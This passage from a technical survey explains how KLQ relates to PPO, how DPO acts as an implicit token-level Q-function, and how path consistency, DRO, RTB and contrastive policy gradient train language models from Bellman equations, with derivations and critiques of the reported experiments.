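The proof starts from the fact that the minimiser of a squared error is the average target. The new Q-function is therefore a weighted average,

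$$Q_{k+1}=(1-\alpha)\,Q_k+\alpha\,\mathcal{B}Q_k$$

where $\mathcal{B}Q_k$ is the expected undamped λ-return. Averaging Q-values multiplies the corresponding Boltzmann policies, so

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a\mid s)^{1-\alpha}\,\Big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\mathcal{B}Q_k(s,a)/\beta}\Big)^{\alpha}$$

With $\lambda=1$, $\mathcal{B}Q_k$ is the current policy's true Q-function, and this is the closed-form natural-gradient update from above. The same policy also maximises

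$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,\hat A(s,a)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\kappa\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k),\qquad \kappa=\beta\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

where $\hat A$ now stands for the expected advantage of each action. This is the objective of a PPO variant that penalises distance from the previous policy instead of clipping. Halfway damping, $\alpha=0.5$, corresponds to $\kappa=\beta$, and $\alpha=0.1$ corresponds to $\kappa=9\beta$. Stronger damping of the Q-function thus has the same effect as a stronger penalty for leaving the previous policy.

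The variant measures the last KL divergence in the opposite direction from the usual penalty version of PPO. It also fits the value function to damped returns after subtracting $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the new policy, whereas PPO would use that of the old policy. The proposition also requires each regression to reach its exact minimum and the samples to cover every state and action, but a network trained on 192 responses at a time meets neither condition.

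In KLQ, bootstrapping is a step in repeatedly evaluating the current policy. Brown and colleagues use the proposition to suggest that the advantage estimates in PPO can be read in the same way, although people usually treat bootstrapping in PPO only as noise reduction.

However, all the experiments use $\alpha=1$, for which $\kappa$ is zero. The matching version of PPO then has no penalty for moving away from the previous policy, the restraint that "proximal" refers to in PPO's name. In practice, stopping after four updates limits this movement somewhat, because a partial step towards an undamped target resembles a full step towards a damped one. The proposition does not quantify this damping, so although it relates the two families, it does not imply that KLQ as tested will behave like PPO with clipping.

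### How KLQ performed

The tests used two standard tasks, summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR) and writing the final reply in a dialogue (Anthropic-HH). The starting policies were fine-tuned versions of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Each run covered 75,000 responses and took about five hours on four A100 GPUs. PPO and KLQ both used a public training library's default settings, which the library's developers had chosen for PPO.

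The two methods reached similar rewards on both tasks, although KLQ sometimes lagged slightly on dialogue. Both took 5 hours 16 minutes on TL;DR, and their times on dialogue were within two minutes of each other. Varying $\beta$ changed the trade-off between reward and KL divergence, but the methods still looked alike, and most of the differences appeared to be noise between runs. With $\beta=0.05$, the KLQ loss implies a value-loss weight of 20 at the first update, yet the reward curves show no collapse like the one a weight of 100 caused on Atari.

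Brown and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ and found that 0.95 was at or near the best setting for KLQ, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues had found that $\lambda=1$ worked best for the policy gradient on similar tasks. Brown and colleagues suggest that bootstrapping may help, at least when learning Q-values from one response per prompt. KLQ seemed somewhat less sensitive to the learning rate than PPO.

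KLQ did best when GPT-4o mini compared the two methods' final responses. GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses at every tested value of $\beta$ on both tasks, and most strongly at high values on TL;DR. Brown and colleagues suggest that KLQ may generalise better because it handles the KL penalty in a more principled way, but they did not test this explanation.

The comparison used only 32 prompts per task. The judge saw each pair of responses in both orders to control for position bias, which gives 64 verdicts for each value of $\beta$. But both verdicts on a prompt concern the same two responses, so the effective sample is closer to 32. With 32 independent comparisons and evenly matched methods, the standard error of the win rate is about 9 percentage points. A 95% interval therefore extends about 17 points either way, and a method would have to win around 70% of the prompts before chance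 became an unlikely explanation. Reliably detecting a true win rate of 55% would take about 800 prompts. The paper reports 80% intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% ones.

The agreement across values of $\beta$ is some evidence, because each value required training a new pair of models. However, all of these comparisons use the same prompts and judge, so an unusual set of prompts, or a bias in the judge such as a preference for longer answers, could favour one method every time. The researchers also lacked the computing power for many repeated runs, so chance variation in training may account for part of the difference. The results support the claim that a regression on Q-values can train a small language model about as well as PPO, for the same computation and without retuning, but they are too few to show that it produces better responses.

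## Direct preference optimisation as an implicit Q-function

The usual derivation of DPO treats a whole response as one action. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the same loss also follows from the token-level formulation. Under that formulation, a model trained with DPO is the optimal Q-function for a reward that fits the recorded preferences, and β times each token's log-ratio is its soft advantage under that reward. This result is exact, but it does not guarantee accurate token scores, because every language model is the optimal Q-function for some reward, and preferences between whole responses rarely contain enough information to show which tokens made a response better or worse.

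### DPO from the Bellman equation

The derivation starts from the earlier equation that combined the soft Bellman equation with the log-ratio identity, now solved for the reward:

$$r(s_t,y_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}+V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t+1})$$

Now add this up over a complete response. Every intermediate value appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the value after the last token is zero. Only the value of the prompt is left:

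$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,y_t)=V^*(x)+\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

The term $V^*(x)$ equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ from the bandit derivation. As before, it cancels in the reward difference between two responses to the same prompt, which leaves the DPO loss.

In the two-token example, the response aa has scores of 0.194 and 0.566. They add up to 0.760, which is its reward of 2 minus the prompt's value of 1.240.

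The token-level derivation allows rewards at any token, but the cancellation requires both responses to start from the same prompt and run to the end. If one is cut off halfway, the value of the unfinished text remains in the sum, and DPO omits it. The transitions must also be deterministic. Rafailov and colleagues suggest using DPO for conversations and for agents that browse the web, but there the sum contains an extra term, the difference between the value of the reply that arrived and the average value of possible replies. This difference is luck, and DPO would credit it to the model, just as the bandit formula did in the earlier example with a random tool.

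### A reward for every Q-function

Each reward function has exactly one optimal Q-function, which the backward recursion computes. Conversely, any table of Q-values is optimal for exactly one reward function, $Q(s_t,y_t)-V(s_{t+1})$, where $V$ is the soft value of each text, computed from the table.

Two different rewards cannot share a Q-function. If they differ, there is some point where they differ and after which they agree. The value of what follows that point is the same under both, so the Q-values there must differ. Rafailov and colleagues point out that earlier versions of this result needed a discount factor below 1. Text generation doesn't need one, because a growing text never returns to an earlier state.

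However, a policy leaves a free constant in each state's Q-values, and changing that constant changes the corresponding reward. If both Q-values after a rise by 5, the second token earns 5 more and the first token a earns 5 less. This is an instance of potential-based reward shaping, which adds the change in some function $\Phi$ of the text to each reward:

$$r'(s_t,y_t)=r(s_t,y_t)+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

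Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The log-ratio times β is the original reward shaped with $\Phi=V^*$. This implies Rafailov and colleagues' theorem that every reward fitting the Bradley–Terry model is equivalent, up to shaping, to one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This shaping lowers the total reward for a response by $V^*(x)$, which is the same for all responses to the prompt $x$, so the predicted preferences are unchanged too. This requires $\Phi$ to be zero at the end of every response, because otherwise shaping could change the totals by any amount.

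The table shows three equivalent rewards for the two-token example. Each pair of numbers gives the rewards for the first and second token.

| Response | Reward at the end | Reward spread out | Log-ratio times β |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 0.194, 0.566 |
| ab | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 0.194, −1.434 |
| ba | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | −0.240, 0 |
| bb | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | −0.240, 0 |

All three have the same optimal policy and predict the same preferences, and DPO always finds the last one. DPO can therefore learn the optimal policy for any token-level reward, but it cannot determine which one produced the preferences.

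*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a fixed policy, the rewards that make it optimal correspond one-to-one to functions of the state, written $V^*$ here. The original DPO paper had shown only that every policy is optimal for at least one reward.

### What a token's log-ratio measures

When only the last token earns a reward, the equation for every earlier token reduces to

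$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

So the log-ratio measures how much the token changes the best score still achievable. For the last token, the final reward replaces $V^*(s_{t+1})$. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) derives the same structure for DPO's optimum, using a recursion that starts from the final reward.

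In the earlier example, the model has an 80% chance of success until it makes a fatal error at token 300. If this model is the reference and success earns a reward of 1, then with β = 0.1 the soft value is 0.978 just before the error and 0 after it. The optimal policy is therefore about 17,600 times less likely than the reference policy to produce the fatal token. Later tokens have log-ratios of zero, however bad they look, because they can't change the outcome. A correct token can also have a log-ratio near zero if the reference model would almost certainly have written it anyway.

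### Evidence from a summarisation model

Rafailov and colleagues looked for this pattern in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, the writer asked whether to negotiate an offer of $38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers altered a correct summary to report an offer of 250k for a "management position", then coloured each token by its log-ratio. The altered tokens stood out, while the scores of the others hardly changed. The second error also stood out, even though the text before it already contained the first. Two further examples, with a false "busted knee" and a false "iPhone", gave similar results.

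Three hand-picked examples are weak evidence, and the researchers call the result qualitative. By contrast, the thesis *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows one pair of responses in which DPO's token scores track sentence quality poorly. Log-ratios can also be localised without preference training. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) compared the token probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B with and without a user profile in the prompt, such as a preference for mornings. The differences were concentrated on tokens related to the profile. Localised log-ratios may therefore show only that two versions of a model assign different probabilities to specific words.

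A second experiment concerned search. Suppose an algorithm looks for the $K$ tokens with the highest total of rewards, reference terms and remaining value. Substituting the reward formula gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{K}\big[r(s_t,y_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)\big]+V^*(s_{K+1})=V^*(x)+\beta\sum_{t=1}^{K}\log\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)$$

(The published formula mistakenly has a minus sign before the prompt's value, but this doesn't affect the ranking because that value is the same for every candidate.) Searching with a reward and a value function is thus equivalent to searching for the most probable text under the optimal policy. The simplest way to do this is beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial responses at each step and extends them.

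Rafailov and colleagues tested beam search on 256 held-out posts and used GPT-4 to compare the model's summaries with the human-preferred ones. Five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% over a single beam, about as much as other researchers had gained from a separately trained value function. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. The researchers interpret this as over-optimisation of the learned reward.

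The gain is too large to be sampling noise, but beam search can also help models without preference training. Because the experiment covered only DPO models, we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the learned reward. The decline with more beams fits the theory better. A perfect search always returns the most probable response, whereas sampling from the optimal policy maximises the KL-penalised objective. In the two-token example, always answering aa scores only about half as much as sampling from that policy. Thorough search also loses some of the penalty's protection against errors in the reward.

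### Why chosen responses become less likely

One would expect DPO to make chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. In practice, the probability of both often falls, and only the gap between them grows. Rafailov and colleagues explain this with an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

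The average log-ratio over the reference policy's own responses starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the trained policy changes. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses before running DPO. If this makes the chosen responses typical samples from the reference policy, their average log-ratio must fall too.

In the experiments, both averages fell when the model was fine-tuned first. Without fine-tuning, there was no clear trend, and the log-ratios of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

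The effect does not require the reference policy to be fine-tuned only on chosen responses. Suppose the reference policy in the two-token example writes both responses in each pair, and labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model. With β = 1, the average log-ratio at the optimum is −0.03 for chosen responses and −0.45 for rejected ones. With β = 0.1, the averages are −6.5 and −10.7. The average for chosen responses falls because a weak penalty concentrates the optimal policy on the best response, and many chosen responses are only better than the one they were paired with.

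So a falling likelihood does not by itself mean that training has gone wrong. But the argument applies only to the optimum, so it cannot be used to predict where a partly trained network moves the lost probability. Rafailov and colleagues warn that this probability may go to responses outside the data, which could cause over-fitting.

### What DPO does not learn from

In Q-learning, the rewards are known, and training reduces the error by which the network's Q-values violate the Bellman equation. DPO has no such error to reduce, because its reward is whatever makes the equation true for the current model. The equation therefore holds whatever the network's weights, even if they are random. The loss does not bootstrap from an estimate of the next state's value, and all the information comes from the preferences.

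How well those preferences determine token credit depends on how many responses they cover. If the comparisons link every possible response to a prompt, they fix all the differences between the responses' log-ratios. Adding up the probabilities of all continuations then fixes the log-ratio of each token. With less data, the credit is ambiguous. Suppose the data contain only comparisons of aa with ba, and aa wins 73% of them. DPO then requires only that the two log-ratios differ by 1 (with β = 1), which at least two quite different policies achieve:

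- Start with a 73% of the time, and choose the second token at random. All the credit falls on the first token.
- Choose the first token at random. Then write a 73% of the time after a, and 27% of the time after b. All the credit falls on the second token.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point with linear algebra. It represents each comparison as a row of a matrix, with a column for every state-action pair. Any change to the log-probabilities that the matrix maps to zero leaves the loss unchanged. Since there are far more state-action pairs than comparisons, many policies fit the data equally well, including some that favour actions absent from it.

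Coverage is especially hard to achieve for language. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) notes that the last state of a response contains the entire response, so covering the states is about as hard as covering all the responses.

A typical dataset has one pair of responses per prompt, so DPO must generalise across prompts to learn useful token-level credit. Its gradient gives every token in a pair the same weight, with a positive sign in the chosen response and a negative sign in the rejected one. If the two responses begin with the same words, the gradient terms for those words cancel exactly. Elsewhere, words that appear equally often in chosen and rejected responses are pushed both up and down, while words typical of one kind of response accumulate a positive or negative score.

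This averaging needs a lot of data. *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (2025) gives an example from programming. Usually only a small part of a failed program is wrong, but DPO also lowers the probability of the correct code that follows the error.

### Recent tests of token credit

In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly tested how DPO assigns credit. They sampled answers to mathematics and programming problems, paired a correct answer with an incorrect one for each problem, and trained reward models on the pairs. The evaluation tasks included choosing the best of several complete answers and, in ProcessBench, finding the erroneous step in a worked solution.

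Their own method uses the same log-ratios but trains them differently. For every partial answer, it sums the log-ratios so far, divides by the length, and trains the result to predict whether the finished answer will be correct. The table shows average accuracy for choosing answers and the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for finding errors.

| Model | Choosing answers: DPO | Choosing answers: prefix training | Finding errors: DPO | Finding errors: prefix training |
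|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3 | 28.1 | 27.8 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.4 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7 | 8.6 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.9 | 20.7 | 31.9 | 38.3 |

DPO is nearly as good at ranking complete answers but clearly worse at locating errors. We would expect this if training fixes the total reward for each response but only loosely constrains how that total is divided among tokens. However, the ProcessBench solutions have a different format from the training answers, so some of the deficit in locating errors may reflect poor transfer to new formats rather than poor credit assignment.

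Gao and colleagues also used the token scores as an extra signal in GRPO, alongside the usual check of the final answer. DPO's scores raised average accuracy from 33.5 to 34.3 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 4.2 to 4.5 for the smaller Llama, but lowered it from 14.5 to 14.0 and from 9.8 to 8.8 for the other two models. Scores from prefix training raised average accuracy for all four, though by only 0.1 for the larger Llama.

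A likely cause of the weakness is that log-ratios are tied to particular words. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared log-ratio rewards with ordinary reward models, which compute a score from the network's internal representation. The two types can use the same data, loss and starting model. The log-ratio version relied more on superficial token-level cues and often generalised worse, especially when the wording changed.

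Token credit also shifts during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) found that the ranking of tokens by log-ratio size gradually approached the final ranking, but the top 20% overlapped only partly between checkpoints. In a separate run with learned token weights, the early and final top 20% shared 33.6% of their tokens, compared with 20% expected by chance.

### If people judge by regret

The preference models described so far use the total reward of each response. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people instead judge regret, meaning how far behaviour falls short of the best available. Suppose a robot earns a reward only for reaching a goal, and a person compares two short clips in which it never does. If the robot moves towards the goal in one clip and away from it in the other, both have a total reward of zero, but the second has higher regret. In the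 paper's experiments, regret also matched human choices better than total reward did.

Hejna and colleagues' contrastive preference learning (CPL) builds on this idea. It scores a clip by the sum of its optimal soft advantages, which is the negative of its regret, and replaces each advantage with the policy's log-probability. Its loss looks like DPO's, but it also applies to clips that start from different states. Learning the advantages with a separate network would be harder, because optimal advantages must satisfy a normalisation condition in every state, which a policy's probabilities satisfy automatically.

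The total-reward and regret models predict identical preferences between complete responses to the same prompt, because the advantages of a response add up to its total reward minus $V^*(x)$, and $V^*(x)$ cancels in the comparison. Their predictions differ for fragments. In the two-token example with the reward at the end, the first tokens a and b both have zero reward, so the total-reward model predicts an even split. The tokens' advantages are 0.194 and −0.240, so the regret model predicts that 61% of people prefer a.

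This also helps explain why methods that assume people judge total reward can work even if people judge regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that the function these methods learn as a reward is then the optimal advantage, and Hejna and colleagues prove that using the optimal advantage as a reward preserves the optimal policy.

In simulated robot tasks with many comparisons per clip, CPL beat the reinforcement-learning baselines on five of six tasks. It also trained 1.6 times faster than a baseline that learns a reward and a Q-function, with less than a quarter of the parameters. However, a program generated the preferences from estimated regret, which favours CPL. Results were mixed with small sets of human preferences. CPL scored 109 on one dataset, where the reward-and-Q-function baseline scored 89, but 48 on another, where the baseline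 scored 72.

Cho and colleagues object that CPL's advantage is not quite regret. It assumes that after each action the optimal policy takes over, although the behaviour in the data may come from a much worse policy $\pi$. Their definition of negative regret is $Q^\pi-V^*$, and they prove that

$$Q^*(s_t,a)-Q^{\pi}(s_t,a)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{k>t}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_k)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_k)\big)$$

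For the reference policy in the two-token example, the Q-value of starting with a is 1 instead of 1.434. The difference of 0.434 is the KL divergence at the second token. Policy-labelled preference learning adds this correction to the loss, so it requires a label showing which policy produced each clip. Without that label, contradictory preferences caused by different policies look like randomness in the environment.

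The method beat CPL in 22 of 24 comparisons on six robot tasks. Its lead was largest on picking an object from a bin. When the data for that task came from a mixture of weaker and stronger policies, CPL's success rate fell to 1%, while the new method reached 60%. These preferences also came from estimated regret, and the experiments did not include language. The case for the correction is weaker for text, because someone who reads two finished answers doesn't need to guess how a policy would have continued them.

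### Methods that use the token reading

*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) derives token-level DPO (TDPO) from a different objective. At each token, TDPO maximises the reference policy's ordinary advantage minus a KL penalty. The solution has the Boltzmann form, but with the reference policy's Q-function in place of $Q^*$, so it ignores the gains from improving the policy at later tokens. In the two-token example, this solution chooses a and b equally often as the first token and scores 1.217, slightly below the optimum of 1.240.

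Substituting this solution into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss with an extra term. The score of a response becomes

$$\beta\sum_t\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Zeng and colleagues also tested a modified version, which gives the KL term a weight of 0.5 and blocks its gradient for the chosen response. On Anthropic's dialogue data, accuracy was 59.4% for DPO, 60.1% for the derived loss and 67.3% for the modified version. Most of the accuracy gain therefore came from changes that were not derived from the theory, although the derived loss did make responses considerably more varied.

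Other methods give tokens unequal weights. *TIS-DPO* (2024) adds importance weights to TDPO, *TGDPO* (2025) adds guidance from a token-level reward, and *TLRS-DPO* (2026) uses log-ratios in rejected responses to find risky tokens. Weighting a log-ratio amounts to changing β at that token. The values still telescope if the weight depends only on the text before the token, because the Bellman equations then hold with a different β in each state. If the weight depends on the token itself or on what follows, the values no longer telescope and the loss is only a heuristic.

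The latter applies to *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-4o scores every sentence on five qualities and those scores weight the log-ratios. On Arena-Hard, a test of instruction following, Qwen2-7B won 30.3% of comparisons when trained with 2D-DPO and 29.4% with DPO. Llama-3-8B won 27.0% with 2D-DPO and 25.9% with DPO. These gains are smaller than the reported uncertainty of about two points either way. TDPO did worse than DPO on the same test, at 25.9% with Qwen2-7B and 23.4% with Llama-3-8B.

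Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, use log-ratios only to choose which tokens to train on. They train a small model with DPO, then select the 30% of tokens with the highest log-ratios in each chosen response and the 30% with the lowest in each rejected one. They then train a larger model on only those tokens, with a loss that needs no reference model. Llama-2-13B trained this way won 15.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons, compared with 13.5% for DPO and 14.7% for SimPO. Raising the share of selected tokens beyond 30–50% made little difference, which suggests that the log-ratios identify many tokens that can safely be left out.

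The selection depended heavily on how much data the small model was trained on. When Yang and colleagues trained the small model on less than 40% of the preference pairs, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that learned from its selections ended up worse than before training. The threshold was 50% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 70% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

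## Learning from stored responses with Bellman equations

DPO can learn from stored responses, but the only information it uses about their quality is which of two was preferred. If the stored responses have numerical rewards, a policy and its values can instead be trained with a loss that measures how far they are from satisfying the soft Bellman equations. If the stored responses cover enough of the possible responses, this loss is zero only at the optimum, regardless of who wrote them. Methods based on this idea differ mainly in how they obtain the soft value $V$.

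### Path consistency

Earlier sections combined the soft Bellman equation with the log-ratio identity. Solved for the value before a token, the result is

$$V^*(s_t)=r_t-\beta\,\ell^*_t+V^*(s_{t+1}),\qquad \ell^*_t=\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

The same equation holds at the next token, so we can substitute it for $V^*(s_{t+1})$, and continue until the response ends and the value is zero:

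$$V^*(s_t)=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\big(r_k-\beta\,\ell^*_k\big)$$

*Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) calls this property path consistency. If we stop after $d$ tokens instead, $V^*(s_{t+d})$ remains on the right-hand side.

The equation holds separately for every continuation that the reference policy can produce, including bad ones, with no average on the right-hand side. In the earlier two-token example with $\beta=1$, both continuations after a give 1.434. The worse continuation has a lower reward, but the optimal policy also makes it less likely, and the two effects cancel exactly.

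Nachum and colleagues also prove the converse. If a policy $\pi$ and a value function $V$ satisfy the one-token equation everywhere, then

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s))/\beta}$$

where $s'$ is the text after token $a$. Probabilities sum to 1, which forces $V(s)$ to be the soft maximum of $r+V(s')$. That is the soft Bellman equation, and working back from the end of the response leaves only one solution, $V^*$ and $\pi^*$. One can therefore train a policy and a value function together by minimising the squares of the errors

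$$C_t=-V_\phi(s_t)+V_\phi(s_{t+d})+\sum_{k=t}^{t+d-1}\Big(r_k-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid s_k)}\Big)$$

This is path consistency learning (PCL). The original version used an entropy bonus instead of a reference policy. In *Trust-PCL* (2017), Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues added a KL penalty relative to a reference policy, whose weights were a slowly updated average of the policy's own recent weights. On simulated control tasks, Trust-PCL earned higher rewards from less data than TRPO, a leading on-policy method at the time. The language-model methods below keep the reference policy fixed.

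### Why any response will do

A policy gradient is an average over responses from the current policy. If the responses come from another policy $\mu$, the usual correction multiplies each response's term in the average by an importance weight, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$. These weights easily become extreme. If every token is 2% more likely under $\pi_\theta$ than under $\mu$, the weight of a 500-token response is $1.02^{500}$, or about 20,000. Importance weights also require the probabilities under $\mu$, which are unknown for human-written text.

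Path consistency needs no such correction, because the same condition applies to every response. The source of the data determines only how much each error counts towards the total loss. Every error is zero at the optimum, so this weighting matters only if the network cannot bring all the errors to zero.

The log-ratios also allow path consistency to use rewards summed over many tokens, even if some of those tokens were not optimal choices. In ordinary Q-learning, such a sum is a valid target only if the later tokens were optimal. For instance, the response ab earns 0, which is a poor estimate of the prompt's value. Path consistency subtracts the response's log-ratio of −1.240 from this reward and gets the correct value, 1.240.

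Random environments are harder because the error for a single sample is not zero even at the optimum, for example when a tool's reply depends on chance. Nachum and colleagues point out that the squared error is then biased, as it is in Q-learning. Training can lower the loss by adjusting later values to offset chance outcomes, without improving the policy. Plain text generation does not have this problem, because the current text and the chosen token fully determine the next state.

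PCL learned from both fresh and stored episodes, favouring stored episodes with high rewards. It beat strong actor-critic and Q-learning baselines on several benchmarks, although *Trust-PCL* describes those tasks as relatively simple. Both families are special cases of PCL. If one network supplies the policy and $V$, and each path is one step long, PCL becomes a form of soft Q-learning. With only fresh data and $\beta$ close to zero, it becomes a slight variation of A2C, the actor-critic method in the Atari tests.

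### Learning the value

For a complete response, path consistency reduces to

$$r(x,y)-\beta\,\ell^*(x,y)=V^*(x)$$

where $\ell^*(x,y)$ is the log-ratio of the whole response under the optimal policy. The left side must be the same for every response to a prompt, but we cannot compute $V^*(x)=\beta\log Z(x)$ directly.

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, train a second network $V_\phi$ to predict it. Their method, direct reward optimisation (DRO), minimises

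$$\mathcal L_{\text{DRO}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\Big(r(x,y)-V_\phi(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2$$

DRO needs only individual responses with a score, such as a chatbot's answer and the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Such data are much more plentiful than comparisons. Richemond and colleagues prove that the pair $(\pi^*, V^*)$ is the only minimum of DRO's loss if the data cover exactly the responses that the reference policy can produce.

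In this loss, $V_\phi$ does more than reduce noise. In the earlier two-armed example, the optimal policy picks the better arm 73% of the time, and $V^*$ is 0.62. If the data come from the reference policy and we fix $V$ at 0, the regression settles on 66% instead. With fresh samples from the current policy, the same mistake would do no harm, because a constant baseline averages out. Richemond and colleagues give a bound that covers both cases. If $\pi_V$ is the policy that results from a fixed $V$, then

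$$\Big|\log\frac{\pi_V(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\Big|\le\frac{2}{\beta}\max_{y}\Big|\big(V^{\pi_V}(x)-V(x)\big)\Big(1-\frac{\pi_V(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\Big)\Big|$$

Here $V^{\pi_V}(x)$ is the average, over the stored responses, of the reward minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio. The last factor is zero if the data come from $\pi_V$ itself. A small $\beta$, meaning a weak penalty, makes the bound looser, so errors in the value can have a larger effect.

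If each prompt appears with only one response, a flexible value network $V_\phi$ can memorise the rewards and bring the loss to zero while the policy stays equal to the reference policy. DRO therefore needs either several responses per prompt or a value network that generalises across prompts.

Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) by training T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a public set of scored responses. KTO learns from the same kind of data but assumes that $Z$ is the same for every prompt in a batch. PaLM 2, a larger language model, chose DRO's answers over KTO's 63.4% of the time at 770 million parameters and 57.5% at 3 billion. KTO did best with the strongest of the three penalties tried, so testing stronger ones might have narrowed the gap.

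The second network takes a lot of compute but seems necessary. In a shorter run, DRO won 76.6% of comparisons with the starting model when the policy and the value had separate networks, but only 55.5% when they shared one.

Direct Q-function Optimization (Ji and colleagues, 2024) and OREO also learn a value function alongside the policy. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), who present a competing method in *ShiQ*, object that Direct Q-function Optimization relies on importance weights, which can make its updates noisy.

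### The same loss in another field

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) are models that learn to sample objects with probabilities proportional to a given score. Researchers in this field proposed relative trajectory balance (RTB) for fine-tuning a generative model. RTB learns the normalising constant $Z$ together with the policy and minimises the square of

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}$$

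Multiplying this by $\beta$ gives $r-\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})-\beta\log Z$, which is the path-consistency error for a complete response with $V=\beta\log Z$. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (Deleu, Nouri et al., 2025) uses this to prove that the RTB and Trust-PCL losses are equal up to a factor of $\beta^2$. The same step shows that RTB with a learned $Z(x)$ for each prompt is DRO. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024), by an overlapping team, had already proved the corresponding result for parts of a path, with an entropy bonus.

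The equivalence exposed a misleading comparison in the original RTB paper, which had tested RTB against reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on a simple task. The model started with an even mixture of 25 Gaussian clusters and had to learn a weighted one. RTB reproduced the target, while REINFORCE with a KL penalty missed some of the clusters. Deleu and colleagues traced the failure to the reward, which did not match the intended target. With the right reward, and importance weights for the off-policy data, REINFORCE was as accurate as RTB.

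### Cancelling the value

Subtracting the whole-response equation for one response from the equation for another removes $V^*(x)$, as in the derivation of DPO. Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, turn the difference into a loss. Writing $\ell_\theta$ for the log-ratio of a response, their method (CoPG) minimises

$$\mathbb E\Big(\big[r(x,y)-\beta\,\ell_\theta(x,y)\big]-\big[r(x,y')-\beta\,\ell_\theta(x,y')\big]\Big)^2$$

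CoPG needs two scored responses to each prompt, but no value network and no Bradley–Terry model. The responses can come from different, unknown sources, as long as each source can produce every response that the reference policy can.

If the current policy wrote both responses, the gradient matches that of leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO) with $k=2$, up to scale, with each response serving as the other's baseline. Flet-Berliac and colleagues show that the same formula remains valid for stored responses, but that other baselines generally do not. They tested this on a three-armed bandit, using data in which the best arm was rare. A policy gradient with no baseline made the policy worse than at the start. Using the policy's expected reward as the baseline led to the wrong policy, while CoPG reached the optimum.

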